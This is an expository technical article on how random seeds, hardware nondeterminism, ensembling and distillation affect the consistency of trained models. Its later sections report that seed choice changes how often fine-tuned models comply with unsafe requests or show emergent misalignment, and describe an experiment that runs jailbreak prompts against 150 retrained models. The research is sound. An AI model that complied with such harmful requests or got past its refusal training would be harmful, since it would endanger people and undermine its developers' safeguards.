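# Seed ensembles and the consistency of distilled AI models

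## Random seeds, ensembles and distillation

A random seed is a number that initializes the pseudorandom number generator used in training a neural network. Two networks with the same architecture, data and training procedure but different seeds usually behave differently. A seed ensemble combines several such networks by averaging their outputs or letting them vote, and distillation trains one new network to reproduce the ensemble's outputs. Engineers use the two methods together to get a single model that depends less on the arbitrary choice of seed. How well this works depends on how much of the variation between seeds the ensemble removes and how much of that reduction the distilled model keeps.

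The difference is easy to miss because accuracy, the usual summary score, doesn't show it. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier ten times with the same recipe on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. All the runs reached an accuracy of about 76%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. Yet on average, two of the resulting models gave different labels to 15.2% of the test images.

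### What a seed controls

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, says that the seed mainly determines the initial weights, the numbers that training then adjusts. The random number generator may also determine which training examples go into each minibatch, the small group of examples used for a single update. If training uses data augmentation, the generator determines the random flips and crops applied to images, and if it uses dropout, the generator determines which units are switched off at each step.

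Language models have more than one seed of this kind. The pretraining seed is used in the first, large training run on text, and the post-training seed is used in the later training that shapes the model's behaviour. Post-training starts from the pretrained weights, so its seed mainly affects the order of the data.

No seed controls the order in which a graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting first gives 1. A GPU splits a long sum into pieces and adds them in parallel, and the split depends on the shape of the data and the type of processor, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism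 and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, studied nondeterminism in cuDNN, a widely used library of low-level neural network routines. In one test, it changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%. Users cannot seed this nondeterminism but can switch it off, which slows the routines by roughly 15%.

For this reason, two training runs can differ even when they share a seed. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, by fixing the initial weights, the data order and the augmentation. The five models trained on CPUs agreed on every test image, while those trained on GPUs disagreed on 3.7% of the images.

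### How small a difference is enough

Summers and Dinneen tested which source of randomness matters most. They gave each source its own seed and, for each one, trained 100 copies of a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10 while holding the other sources constant. The choice of source made little difference. Pairs of models disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of test images when only the initial weights, the data order, the augmentation or the cuDNN arithmetic varied, and on 10.7% when everything varied at once.

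They then looked for the smallest change that would have the same effect. They moved one weight in the first layer to the next number that a 32-bit format can represent, for instance from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and changed nothing else. The altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.18 points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three. By the end of training the accuracies were close again, at 90.0% and 90.12%, but the networks still differed. Over 100 runs that differed only in such a one-bit change, pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of images, and the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.21 points, compared with 0.26 when all sources of randomness were active.

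Summers and Dinneen conclude that training is unstable, so any change to the weights causes about the same divergence. The pattern recurred in a small language model and an ImageNet classifier, but not in a linear model, where the one-bit change altered no predictions. It was weaker on MNIST, an easy digit-recognition dataset, where pairs of models disagreed on 0.30% of images after a one-bit change and 0.56% with all sources of variation active.

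Summers and Dinneen's finding that all sources of variation have nearly equal effects may be particular to their set-up. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Bhojanapalli and colleagues, models disagreed on 8.0% of images when everything varied, 5.7% when they shared their initial weights, and 3.7% when only the GPU arithmetic varied. If Summers and Dinneen's finding applied here, these figures would be close together. The two teams used different networks and learning-rate schedules, and neither tested whether that explains the difference in their results. Both sets of results still show that rounding differences alone can change a noticeable share of predictions.

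In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) confirmed the instability with a stricter control. They made two copies of a network, perturbed one, and trained both with identical data order and deterministic arithmetic. They had already checked that unperturbed copies trained this way came out exactly the same. Perturbing a single weight at the start was enough to make the two networks diverge. Their main measure was the loss barrier, which is how far the training loss rises along a straight line between the two finished sets of weights. A high barrier means that the two runs settled in different low-loss regions. Rematching the neurons of the two networks did not lower the barrier, which suggests that the networks compute different functions rather than the same function with its neurons in a different order. Using wider, shallower networks and raising the learning rate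 more slowly at the start reduced the barriers but did not remove them. The study supports the instability claim but does not test the 10.6% figure, because it measured barriers and internal representations rather than how often predictions differ.

The two papers seem to disagree about timing. Kwok and colleagues found that the same perturbation had much less effect after the first 0.5% of training. Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, then introduced randomness, and still got nearly the full spread in accuracy. The likely reason is that Kwok and colleagues perturbed the network once and then held everything fixed, while Summers and Dinneen let in fresh randomness at every remaining step, which could well make a network drift even if it can withstand a single perturbation.

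### Seed ensembles and distillation

A seed ensemble is a group of models, called members, that differ only in their training seed. In many ensembles, the members also differ in recipe, data or architecture. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) separates the two kinds, which matters here because a mixed ensemble provides little evidence about the effect of the seed.

Ensembles commonly combine their members' predictions by averaging the probabilities, averaging the logits (the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities), or taking a vote on each member's top answer. Averaging logits is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling. These methods can give different answers. If three members put the probability of "yes" at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, the vote is "yes", but the average probability is 0.43, so the answer from averaging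 is "no". If they put it at 0.8, 0.8 and 0.01, voting and averaging probabilities (0.54) both give "yes", but averaging logits gives a probability of 0.35, so the answer is "no". A single very confident member has the most influence when logits are averaged, and no more than any other member in a vote.

Averaging the predictions of five runs produces a new predictor with its own score, whereas averaging their scores describes how the training recipe performs. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) reports both for an insurance-pricing model trained with five seeds. The runs had a mean error (Poisson deviance, where lower is better) of 0.28939 with a standard deviation of 0.00021, and their averaged predictions had an error of 0.28903. Adding more runs to the average does not remove shared error, which comes from mistakes that every seed leads to.

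An ensemble of ten members needs ten times the computation of one model for every prediction. Distillation trains a single student model to reproduce the outputs of the ensemble, called the teacher, on a set of inputs, so that only the student has to run when predictions are needed. The teacher's outputs usually contain more information than the correct labels, since they include the probabilities it gave to wrong answers. Distillation does not reduce the computation needed for training, since two ensemble members and a student take three training runs. The student's training also depends on its own random seed. In 2021, Bhojanapalli and colleagues noted that distillation aims to recover the ensemble's accuracy, and that it was unclear whether the student's predictions also become more reproducible.

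### Four measures of seed sensitivity

The toy example below has five inputs, each with two possible answers, and three runs that differ only in their seed. Each entry is the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, so the model is right when the entry exceeds 0.5. Runs A and B follow an illustration in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025), in which two models each score 60% but agree on only 20% of their predictions.

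| Input | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 (right) | 0.9 (right) | 0.9 (right) |
| 2 | 0.6 (right) | 0.4 (wrong) | 0.9 (right) |
| 3 | 0.6 (right) | 0.4 (wrong) | 0.1 (wrong) |
| 4 | 0.4 (wrong) | 0.6 (right) | 0.1 (wrong) |
| 5 | 0.4 (wrong) | 0.6 (right) | 0.1 (wrong) |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 40% |

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Spread of the aggregate score | 11.5 percentage points |
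| Churn | A and B 80%, A and C 20%, B and C 60% |
| Divergence between output distributions | A from B 0.06, A from C 0.34, B from C 0.51 |
| Worst-seed score | 40%, over three runs |

The spread of the aggregate score is the standard deviation of accuracy over runs. Its square is the seed variance of the score, $\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2$ for $n$ runs with scores $s_i$. One can compute a seed variance in the same way for a model's output on a single input. (The quantity that Zhou and colleagues label variance is in fact a standard deviation.)

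Churn is the share of inputs on which two separately trained models give different predictions. It cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, because the models must agree on any input that both get right. Runs A and B reach that limit: each has a 40% error rate, and their churn is 80%.

Two models with equal accuracy can still have high churn because the difference in accuracy counts only the net change. If model A is right and model B wrong on some share of inputs, and the reverse holds on an equal share, the two shares cancel in the accuracy difference but add up in the churn. Inputs that both models get wrong in different ways also add to the churn without affecting the accuracy difference. In Summers and Dinneen's ImageNet runs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.10 points, while models disagreed on 20.7% of images.

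Divergence compares two models' whole output distributions, whereas churn compares only their top answers. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, averaged over inputs, where $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to answer $y$. In the toy example, divergence and churn rank the pairs differently. A and B disagree on four out of five inputs, but always narrowly, so their divergence is small. A and C disagree on only one input, but their divergence is five times as large because C is much more confident than A.

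For language models, *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) measures how much seeds differ by the expected KL divergence over contexts, and argues against using correlation, as earlier work had done. Two untrained models both give nearly uniform probabilities, so their distributions are almost identical, yet their outputs hardly correlate. KL divergence can also reveal a training run that went wrong. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025), two of nine seeds of the open model Pythia-410M were far from the rest, and both had sudden jumps in loss during training.

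The worst-seed score is the lowest score among a stated number of runs. The number has to be stated because the lowest score in thirty runs tends to be lower than the lowest in three runs of the same recipe.

### Telling the sources of variation apart

A language model normally draws each word at random from its output distribution, so the same model can answer the same question in different ways without being retrained. Setting the temperature, which controls how random the draw is, to zero removes this sampling randomness by making the model choose the most probable word every time. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) uses this setting to isolate the randomness of fine-tuning, with five models per condition, each fine-tuned with a different seed. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a small Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on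 the seed.

Even at temperature zero, a model's output can depend on the hardware. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, generated images from fixed prompts and seeds with six trained models. Exact repeats matched bit for bit, but generating the same image in a batch with others, or on another type of GPU, usually changed it. For one model that always picks its most probable output, none of 100 batched images matched the version generated alone. A careful comparison between seeds therefore also keeps the batch and the hardware fixed.

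Distillation calls for one more separation. Pipeline variance is the variance of the student when everything is rerun, with new seeds for the teachers as well as the student. Student variance is the part that remains when the teacher stays fixed and only the student's seed changes. For a student output $f$, a teacher $T$ and a student seed $s$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(f)=\mathbb{E}_T\big[\operatorname{Var}_s(f\mid T)\big]+\operatorname{Var}_T\big(\mathbb{E}_s[f\mid T]\big).$$

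The left side is the pipeline variance. The first term on the right is the student variance, averaged over possible teachers, and the second is the variation that comes from the teachers.

Published experiments often measure either student variance or pipeline variance, but not both. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) retrains a student from one fixed teacher with three seeds, and averages up to 32 answers per problem to reduce sampling randomness. The small variation between its three runs is therefore an estimate of student variance. *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026) comes closer to measuring pipeline variance, because it distills from each of seven separate pools of 24 models. Low student variance does not imply low pipeline variance, because students of one teacher may agree by copying the same mistakes, and a teacher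 trained from new seeds could make different ones.

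## How much the seed changes a trained model

The effect of a new seed depends on what is measured. If an image classifier trains for long enough, the standard deviation of its accuracy on new images is only a few hundredths of a percentage point across seeds. Runs of a language model that score alike on a standard test can range from 0% to 66% accuracy on a grammatical pattern the test does not check. Refusals of harmful requests also vary, and in the one large experiment on them, the pretraining run mattered far more than the post-training seed.

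### Lucky seeds

In *Calibrated Chaos*, Jordan (2023) asked whether a seed that gives a high test score also gives a better model. He trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times at each of four training lengths, changing only the seed. At the longest length, 64 passes through the data, accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart, and some runs exceeded 95%, with about 10% fewer errors than average.

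To test whether those seeds were better or only lucky, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves and scored every run on both. After 64 passes, the two scores were almost uncorrelated. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, and the best single run on the first half was not above average on the second. Picking the seed with the best test score therefore gains almost nothing on new images. After short training, runs that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other, so some runs really were better.

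Jordan's explanation is that, after long training, a run's mistakes on different images are almost independent of each other. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong, and $n$ the number of test images. With independent mistakes, the variance of the test error over runs is

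$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

This is the noise from flipping $n$ biased coins, and it shrinks as the test set grows. After 64 passes, it accounts for nearly all of the observed spread. After 4 passes, it alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.22 points, but the observed one was 0.56.

Subtracting the coin-flip noise from the observed variance and multiplying the result by $n/(n-1)$ gives an unbiased estimate of the true seed variance. This is the variance in accuracy that would remain with unlimited test images from the same source. The later conference version, Jordan's *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (2024), reports a true standard deviation of 0.033 points after 64 passes, compared with 0.149 on the test set. After 4 passes, the true standard deviation was 0.52 points.

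The estimate can also show when rerunning training is worthwhile. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a language model from 2018, 1,000 times each on a task of recognising paraphrases. Both looked unstable, with standard deviations on the test set of 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger, but the estimated true standard deviations were 0.21 and 2.08. Someone who reruns the smaller model and keeps the best result is mostly overfitting the validation set, while doing the same with the larger model can find a run that is really better.

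Jordan's runs also provide evidence on whether all sources of randomness have equal effects, a question on which Summers and Dinneen disagree with Bhojanapalli and colleagues. After one pass through the data, varying only the initial weights, only the data order or only the augmentation gave 25% to 40% less variance than varying all three. After 64 passes, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, compared with 0.160 for varying all three. Changing a single weight by 0.1% at the start of a long training run made two networks disagree on 5.14% of images, compared with 5.19% for two different seeds. These results support Summers and Dinneen for long training and suggest that training length could be one reason other teams found unequal effects.

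### Why separate runs have to disagree

Jordan shows that runs of about equal quality cannot all give the same answers if the ensemble is calibrated, meaning that the share of runs voting for a label matches how often that label is correct. Among images that 70% of runs label "cat", for instance, 70% should be cats. Earlier researchers had found that ensembles of separately trained networks are close to calibrated. For a task with two classes, the argument goes as follows.

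1. Suppose that every run gives identical labels. Every image then has a vote share of 0% or 100% for "cat", and calibration requires all of those labels to be correct. So if a calibrated ensemble's members make any mistakes at all, some of them must disagree.
2. Take the images that a share $q$ of runs label "cat". By calibration, a share $q$ of them are cats. A randomly chosen run mislabels a cat with probability $1-q$ and a non-cat with probability $q$, so its expected error rate on these images is $q(1-q)+(1-q)q=2q(1-q)$.
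3. On any one of these images, a random run is right with probability $q$ or $1-q$, depending on the true label. In both cases the variance of the result is $q(1-q)$, which is half the expected error rate.
4. Averaging over all images and dividing by $n$ gives the part of the test-set variance that comes from having a finite test set. The rest is the true seed variance.

Writing $\text{err}$ for a run's true error rate, $\text{err}_S$ for its error rate on the test set, and $\overline{\text{err}}$ for the average true error rate, the result is

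$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\text{err}_S)\big]=\frac{\overline{\text{err}}}{2n}+\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\operatorname{Var}(\text{err}).$$

With a 10% error rate and 1,000 test images, the first term alone gives a standard deviation of 0.7 points, even if every run is equally good. Jordan tested this term on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, and it closely matched the observed spread ($R^2=0.996$). The term can be estimated from a single training run, which gives a rough error rate. For $k$ classes, Jordan proves only a lower bound on the variance, $\overline{\text{err}}/(nk)$. On the standard ten-class CIFAR-10 task, this bound gives a standard deviation of about 0.075 points, half of what Jordan observed.

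Step 2 also predicts the churn. In a calibrated ensemble, two random runs disagree on an image with probability $2q(1-q)$, which equals the expected error rate, so the churn should equal the members' error rate. Jordan credits this result to Jiang and colleagues (2021). Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 runs fit it, with an error rate of about 10% and disagreement on 10.6% of images. The ImageNet runs of Bhojanapalli and colleagues had an error rate of about 24% but disagreed on only 15.2% of images, so they made the same mistakes more often than calibration allows. A given training recipe therefore need not produce a calibrated ensemble, and Jordan writes that it is still largely a mystery why many do.

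### Test data that differ from the training data

The full title of Jordan's 2023 paper calls the variance between runs "harmless and inevitable". Jordan qualifies "harmless" in the paper, because the result depends on the test images coming from the same source as the training images.

The second term of the formula is the weak point, because calibration puts no limit on the true seed variance. This variance equals the average covariance between a run's errors on two randomly chosen images. The covariance is zero if errors are independent, but positive if a run that mislabels one drawing also tends to mislabel other drawings. In that case, a larger test set does not eliminate the spread between runs.

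Jordan measured this with 1,000 ImageNet classifiers that differed only in their seed. The table gives the estimated true standard deviation of accuracy on five sets of images.

| Test set | Relation to the training images | True standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | Same source | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New sample, intended to match | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | Deliberately different | 0.179 |
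| ImageNet-R | Deliberately different | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Deliberately different | 0.257 |

The variance on ImageNet-Sketch is 58 times that on the validation set, although the standard deviation is still only a quarter of a point. A seed's advantage on one test set hardly carried over to the others. Scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many sketch-like images, had an $R^2$ of 0.14, and every other pair was below 0.01. Jordan leaves open why the variance grows when the data change.

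Even on ordinary test images, "harmless" applies only to average accuracy, since the labels of individual images still change from run to run.

### Behaviour that the training data leave open

Much larger differences appear when the training data are compatible with more than one strategy. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned one pretrained copy of BERT 100 times on MNLI, where the task is to classify whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The seed changed only the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. On 72% of the pairs, the models were either all right or all wrong.

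McCoy and colleagues then evaluated the models on HANS, a test set that exposes shortcuts such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This shortcut fails when the subject and object swap places. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On these examples, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Across all the examples where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The models were reasonably consistent on the other five main categories of HANS, so the seed affected this one weakness rather than their handling of grammar as a whole.

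Models that rely on shared words and models that use word order get nearly the same score on MNLI, so the score cannot be used to tell the two strategies apart. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training loss has many minima and that, because the network has few built-in biases favouring one over another, chance decides which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later evidence for this from Juneja and colleagues (2022), who found that models using the shortcut and models that generalised correctly lie in separate low-loss regions, much like the separated runs of Kwok and colleagues.

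D'Amour and colleagues (2022) call this situation underspecification, meaning that the training data and the usual test score do not determine how a model will behave elsewhere. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) cites them for the findings that runs with almost the same accuracy can differ in their individual predictions and in measures of bias. The paper also describes work on collections of BERT models, such as MultiBERTs, in which researchers varied both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. In that work, changing the pretraining seed added less disagreement on task predictions than changing the fine-tuning seed, but it did change the measured biases.

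### Pretraining a language model again

Researchers have since repeated full pretraining for language models that generate text. Van der Wal and colleagues (2025) released PolyPythias, a collection of ten pretraining runs at each of several model sizes, all on the same text. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* uses five of these runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It tracks the expected KL divergence between seeds during training and finds four stages.

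At first, all models give nearly uniform probabilities to all tokens (words or pieces of words). Between steps 16 and 256 they become more alike, because they are all learning how common each token is and not yet using context. Between steps 256 and about 2,000 they start to use context and diverge sharply. They then slowly become more alike again, starting at about the time they develop induction heads, parts of the network that help them pick up patterns from the text they are given.

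The models' predictions improved steadily throughout training, even while the runs were moving apart. Two runs can both get closer to the true distribution of text and still differ more from each other if they learn to use context in different ways. Runs of the larger models reconverged faster, while runs of the smallest finished training about as far apart as they had been at the start.

Runs agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as determiners and prepositions, but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the finished models differed more than the untrained ones. A test on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences gave a broadly similar pattern of stages. The results cover only English text and small models, and the averages rest on five runs per size. The small number of runs is a concern at 410 million parameters, where two of nine Pythia runs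 went wrong in training. Including such a run would make the seeds look less alike, so it could not have produced the trend towards more agreement in larger models.

Repeating pretraining takes more compute as models grow. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan and colleagues pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in the seed for their initial weights. Chang and colleagues report that each run took about 15,000 A100 GPU-hours, or about 150,000 for all ten. Developers often compare two training datasets by training one model on each, but a higher score is evidence of a better dataset only if the gain is larger than a new seed could produce. Madaan and colleagues therefore compared the seed variance with the 95% confidence interval usually computed for a single model, which reflects only the choice of test questions.

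### Fine-tuning a large model again

Fine-tuning takes much less compute to repeat, and its seed can also have a large effect. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model to reason in Greek. The model has 35 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active for each token. They trained it three times with different seeds but the same data and settings, using LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The seed controlled the initial values of those matrices and the order of the data. The models answered at temperature zero, so random sampling did not affect the results.

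| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than any effect of data or recipe that the two researchers had measured. Jordan's formula gives a standard deviation of 1.1 points for a two-class test with 1,000 questions and a 24% error rate, while the observed standard deviation was 4.4 points. The comparison is loose because this benchmark mixes several kinds of question, but it suggests that the finite test set explains only a small part of the spread.

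Three runs are too few to estimate the seed variance reliably. The 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Two of the runs scored nearly the same and one scored much lower, so the true pattern may be an occasional bad run instead of a steady spread. The low run also omitted the requested final line in 41% of its answers, so part of its lower score may reflect formatting instead of weaker reasoning. The work is a company preprint that covers three model families, but Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran the three-seed test only on Qwen and warn that the size of the gap may differ for the other two.

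They also worked out how many runs a reliable comparison would need. If the standard deviation is $\sigma$ and the difference of interest is $\Delta$, detecting it with 90% probability at the 5% significance level takes about

$$2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each recipe. With $\sigma=4.4$, that is about 11 runs for their largest effect of 6.3 points and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. Some other properties of the model hardly changed with the seed. All three models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words.

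### Harmful answers

The seed also affects how often a fine-tuned model gives harmful answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that a Llama model with 1 billion parameters fulfilled between 73% and 82% of 440 unsafe requests, depending on the seed, after four passes through a harmless set of instructions called Dolly. This was the widest range among about 40 combinations of model, dataset, training length and temperature. Some of it may come from random sampling, since the paper gives the range after discussing answers drawn at temperature 0.7.

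Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, so the study's main finding did not depend on the seed. Smaller effects were less consistent across seeds. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models more harmful on average, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one fine-tuned model could have concluded the opposite.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how reliably emergent misalignment appears. This is a side effect in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two seeds each. A language model then rated the answers from 0 to 10 for alignment. Two of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly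 worse after the insecure code with both seeds. Three were significantly worse with only one seed, and seven with neither. (The text of the paper says six, but its table lists seven, which is the number that adds up to 12.)

These counts overstate how much the seed mattered. In the three mixed cases, the effect went in the same direction with both seeds but was significant with only one. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, dropped 0.99 points with one seed and 2.06 with the other. All five affected models had the smaller effect with the same seed. Two seeds are too few to tell whether this was chance or whether that seed gave all five models the same unfavourable order of examples.

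The seed also affected how early in training the harmful answers appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training before they begin. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint came at step 24 of 40 with one seed, when the model had learned 97% of the task, and at step 12 with the other, when it had learned 75%. A stopping point chosen from the first run would have been too late for the second.

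All these experiments changed the seed only in fine-tuning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) compared the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on both models' instruction data with three seeds. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a different answer when the same facts are framed differently. Models that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared only their instruction data, and the fine-tuning seed added a small amount of variation. However, OLMo and T5 differ in design and pretraining data as well as seed, so the result cannot show whether the data or the particular pretraining run was responsible.

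### Refusals in 150 retrained models

Chang and colleagues designed an experiment that separates the two. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of models with 1 billion parameters. It covers 25 data recipes, which are different choices of pretraining text, with three pretraining runs for each. Each run's seed sets both its initial weights and its data order. They gave all 75 models the same post-training, including examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests. They repeated this with a second post-training seed, which changed only the order of the examples, for a total of 150 models.

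Each model answered the same 3,212 prompts 20 times at temperature 1. The prompts were harmful requests written to get past a model's refusal training. WildGuard, an automatic judge, marked each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. A model's refusal profile is its share of non-refusals on each prompt, and the correlation between two profiles measures how much the two models fail on the same prompts.

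Since 20 answers give only a rough estimate of each share, even the profiles of two copies of one model would not correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the raw correlation $r$ by $\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b}$, where $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the reliabilities of the two profiles. They estimated a profile's reliability by comparing one half of the model's answers with the other. If the raw correlation is 0.76 and both reliabilities are 0.95, the corrected correlation is 0.80.

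| What differs between two models | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Post-training seed | 0.984 |
| Pretraining run, with the same pretraining seed | 0.844 |
| Pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Pretraining seed and data recipe | 0.779 |

Changing the post-training seed made almost no difference to which prompts a model refused. Changing the pretraining seed lowered the correlation between models' refusal profiles by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The three changes ranked in the same order in all 25 recipes. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in one profile that the other can account for. It was 97% after a new post-training seed, 66% after a new pretraining seed and 61% when the data changed as well.

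These results are about which prompts a model fails on. The data recipe matters more for how often a model fails overall. It explained 49% of the variance between models in the average non-refusal rate, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the post-training seed, though the confidence intervals are wide. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model of each, they got the reverse of the order given by the six-model averages 23.4% of the time.

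Models from different runs still failed on many of the same prompts. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts on which one model failed most often and tried them on another model with the same data recipe but a different pretraining seed. The second model failed on them 93% as often as the first. This is partly because some requests are easy for any model to refuse and some attacks work on almost any model. When they removed both effects, on a subset of prompts where they could estimate them, the gap between pairs of models that share a pretraining run and pairs that share only a data recipe grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

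The differences were also specific enough to identify a pretraining run. Chang and colleagues compared the refusal profile of a model with one post-training seed to those of 75 models with the other post-training seed, one for each pretraining run. The closest match came from the same pretraining run in all 75 cases, and 98% of the time when they used 50 randomly chosen prompts instead of the full set.

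**Repeating a run with its own seed.** The row with 0.844 comes from a test in which Chang and colleagues repeated the pretraining of one DataDecide run twice, with its original seed and data but on their own hardware. If the seed determined the refusal profile, the new models should have matched the original about as closely as two models that share a pretraining run match each other. Their correlation of 0.844 was much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds on the same data recipe. The seed therefore does not fix the outcome, and small arithmetic differences between GPU runs are enough to produce a largely different profile. The test covers only one original run, and its confidence interval reflects the choice of prompts, so another run could give a somewhat different figure.

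They also trained models that shared only the initial weights or only the data order with another run. Neither kind of sharing detectably raised the correlation. This agrees with Summers and Dinneen's finding that any small change makes training follow a different path.

The pretraining seed mattered more in this experiment, whereas the fine-tuning seed caused more disagreement in BERT's task predictions. This may be because fine-tuning BERT starts from a new output layer with random weights, while the post-training seed in this experiment changed only the order of the examples. The studies also measured different things, so neither result shows which seed matters more in general.

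**Errors of the judge.** WildGuard, the judge model, often failed to recognise refusals. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 0.528, which fell to 0.278 after a check. Such errors could distort the comparison, because models with the same pretraining run tend to give similar answers, and the judge may mislabel them in the same way. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model produced each. With their labels, correlations were 0.156 higher between models that shared a pretraining run than between models that shared only their data. With WildGuard's labels for the same answers, the difference was 0.203. The effect is therefore real in these four models but probably smaller than WildGuard's labels imply, and its confidence interval is wide (0.036 to 0.294).

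None of the models has more than 1 billion parameters. On one data recipe, the gap between sharing a pretraining run and sharing only the data was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. Three sizes are too few to predict the gap in much larger models. All the models also belong to one family and were post-trained with one method, although the gap was about the same when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples with others. Based on the compute used in Madaan and colleagues' runs, three pretraining runs of a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 45,000 GPU-hours before any post-training. The experiment has no known replication at that size.

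## What averaging over seeds removes and what it leaves

Averaging the outputs of $K$ models that differ only in their seed divides the seed variance by $K$. Every error the models share remains in the average, and the lower variance does not guarantee more accurate labels or more repeatable answers.

### The 1/K law

Take one input, and let $f_i$ be the output of the model trained with seed $i$. This can be a logit, a probability or a predicted number. The training data stay fixed and each seed is an independent random draw, so the outputs are independent of each other and have the same variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of their average $\bar f$ is

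$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar f)=\frac{1}{K^2}\Big[\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(f_i)+\sum_{i\neq j}\operatorname{Cov}(f_i,f_j)\Big]=\frac{K\sigma^2+0}{K^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{K}.$$

The standard deviation falls more slowly than the variance, by a factor of $\sqrt K$ when $K$ models are averaged. If a predicted probability has a standard deviation of 0.2 from seed to seed, averaging four models reduces it to 0.1 and averaging 16 reduces it to 0.05. A student distilled from the average adds some variance of its own.

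The law holds for any distribution shape, but only for the quantity the ensemble averages. Averaging logits divides their variance by $K$. The variance of anything computed from the averaged logits, such as a label or an accuracy score, can fall faster, fall more slowly or rise.

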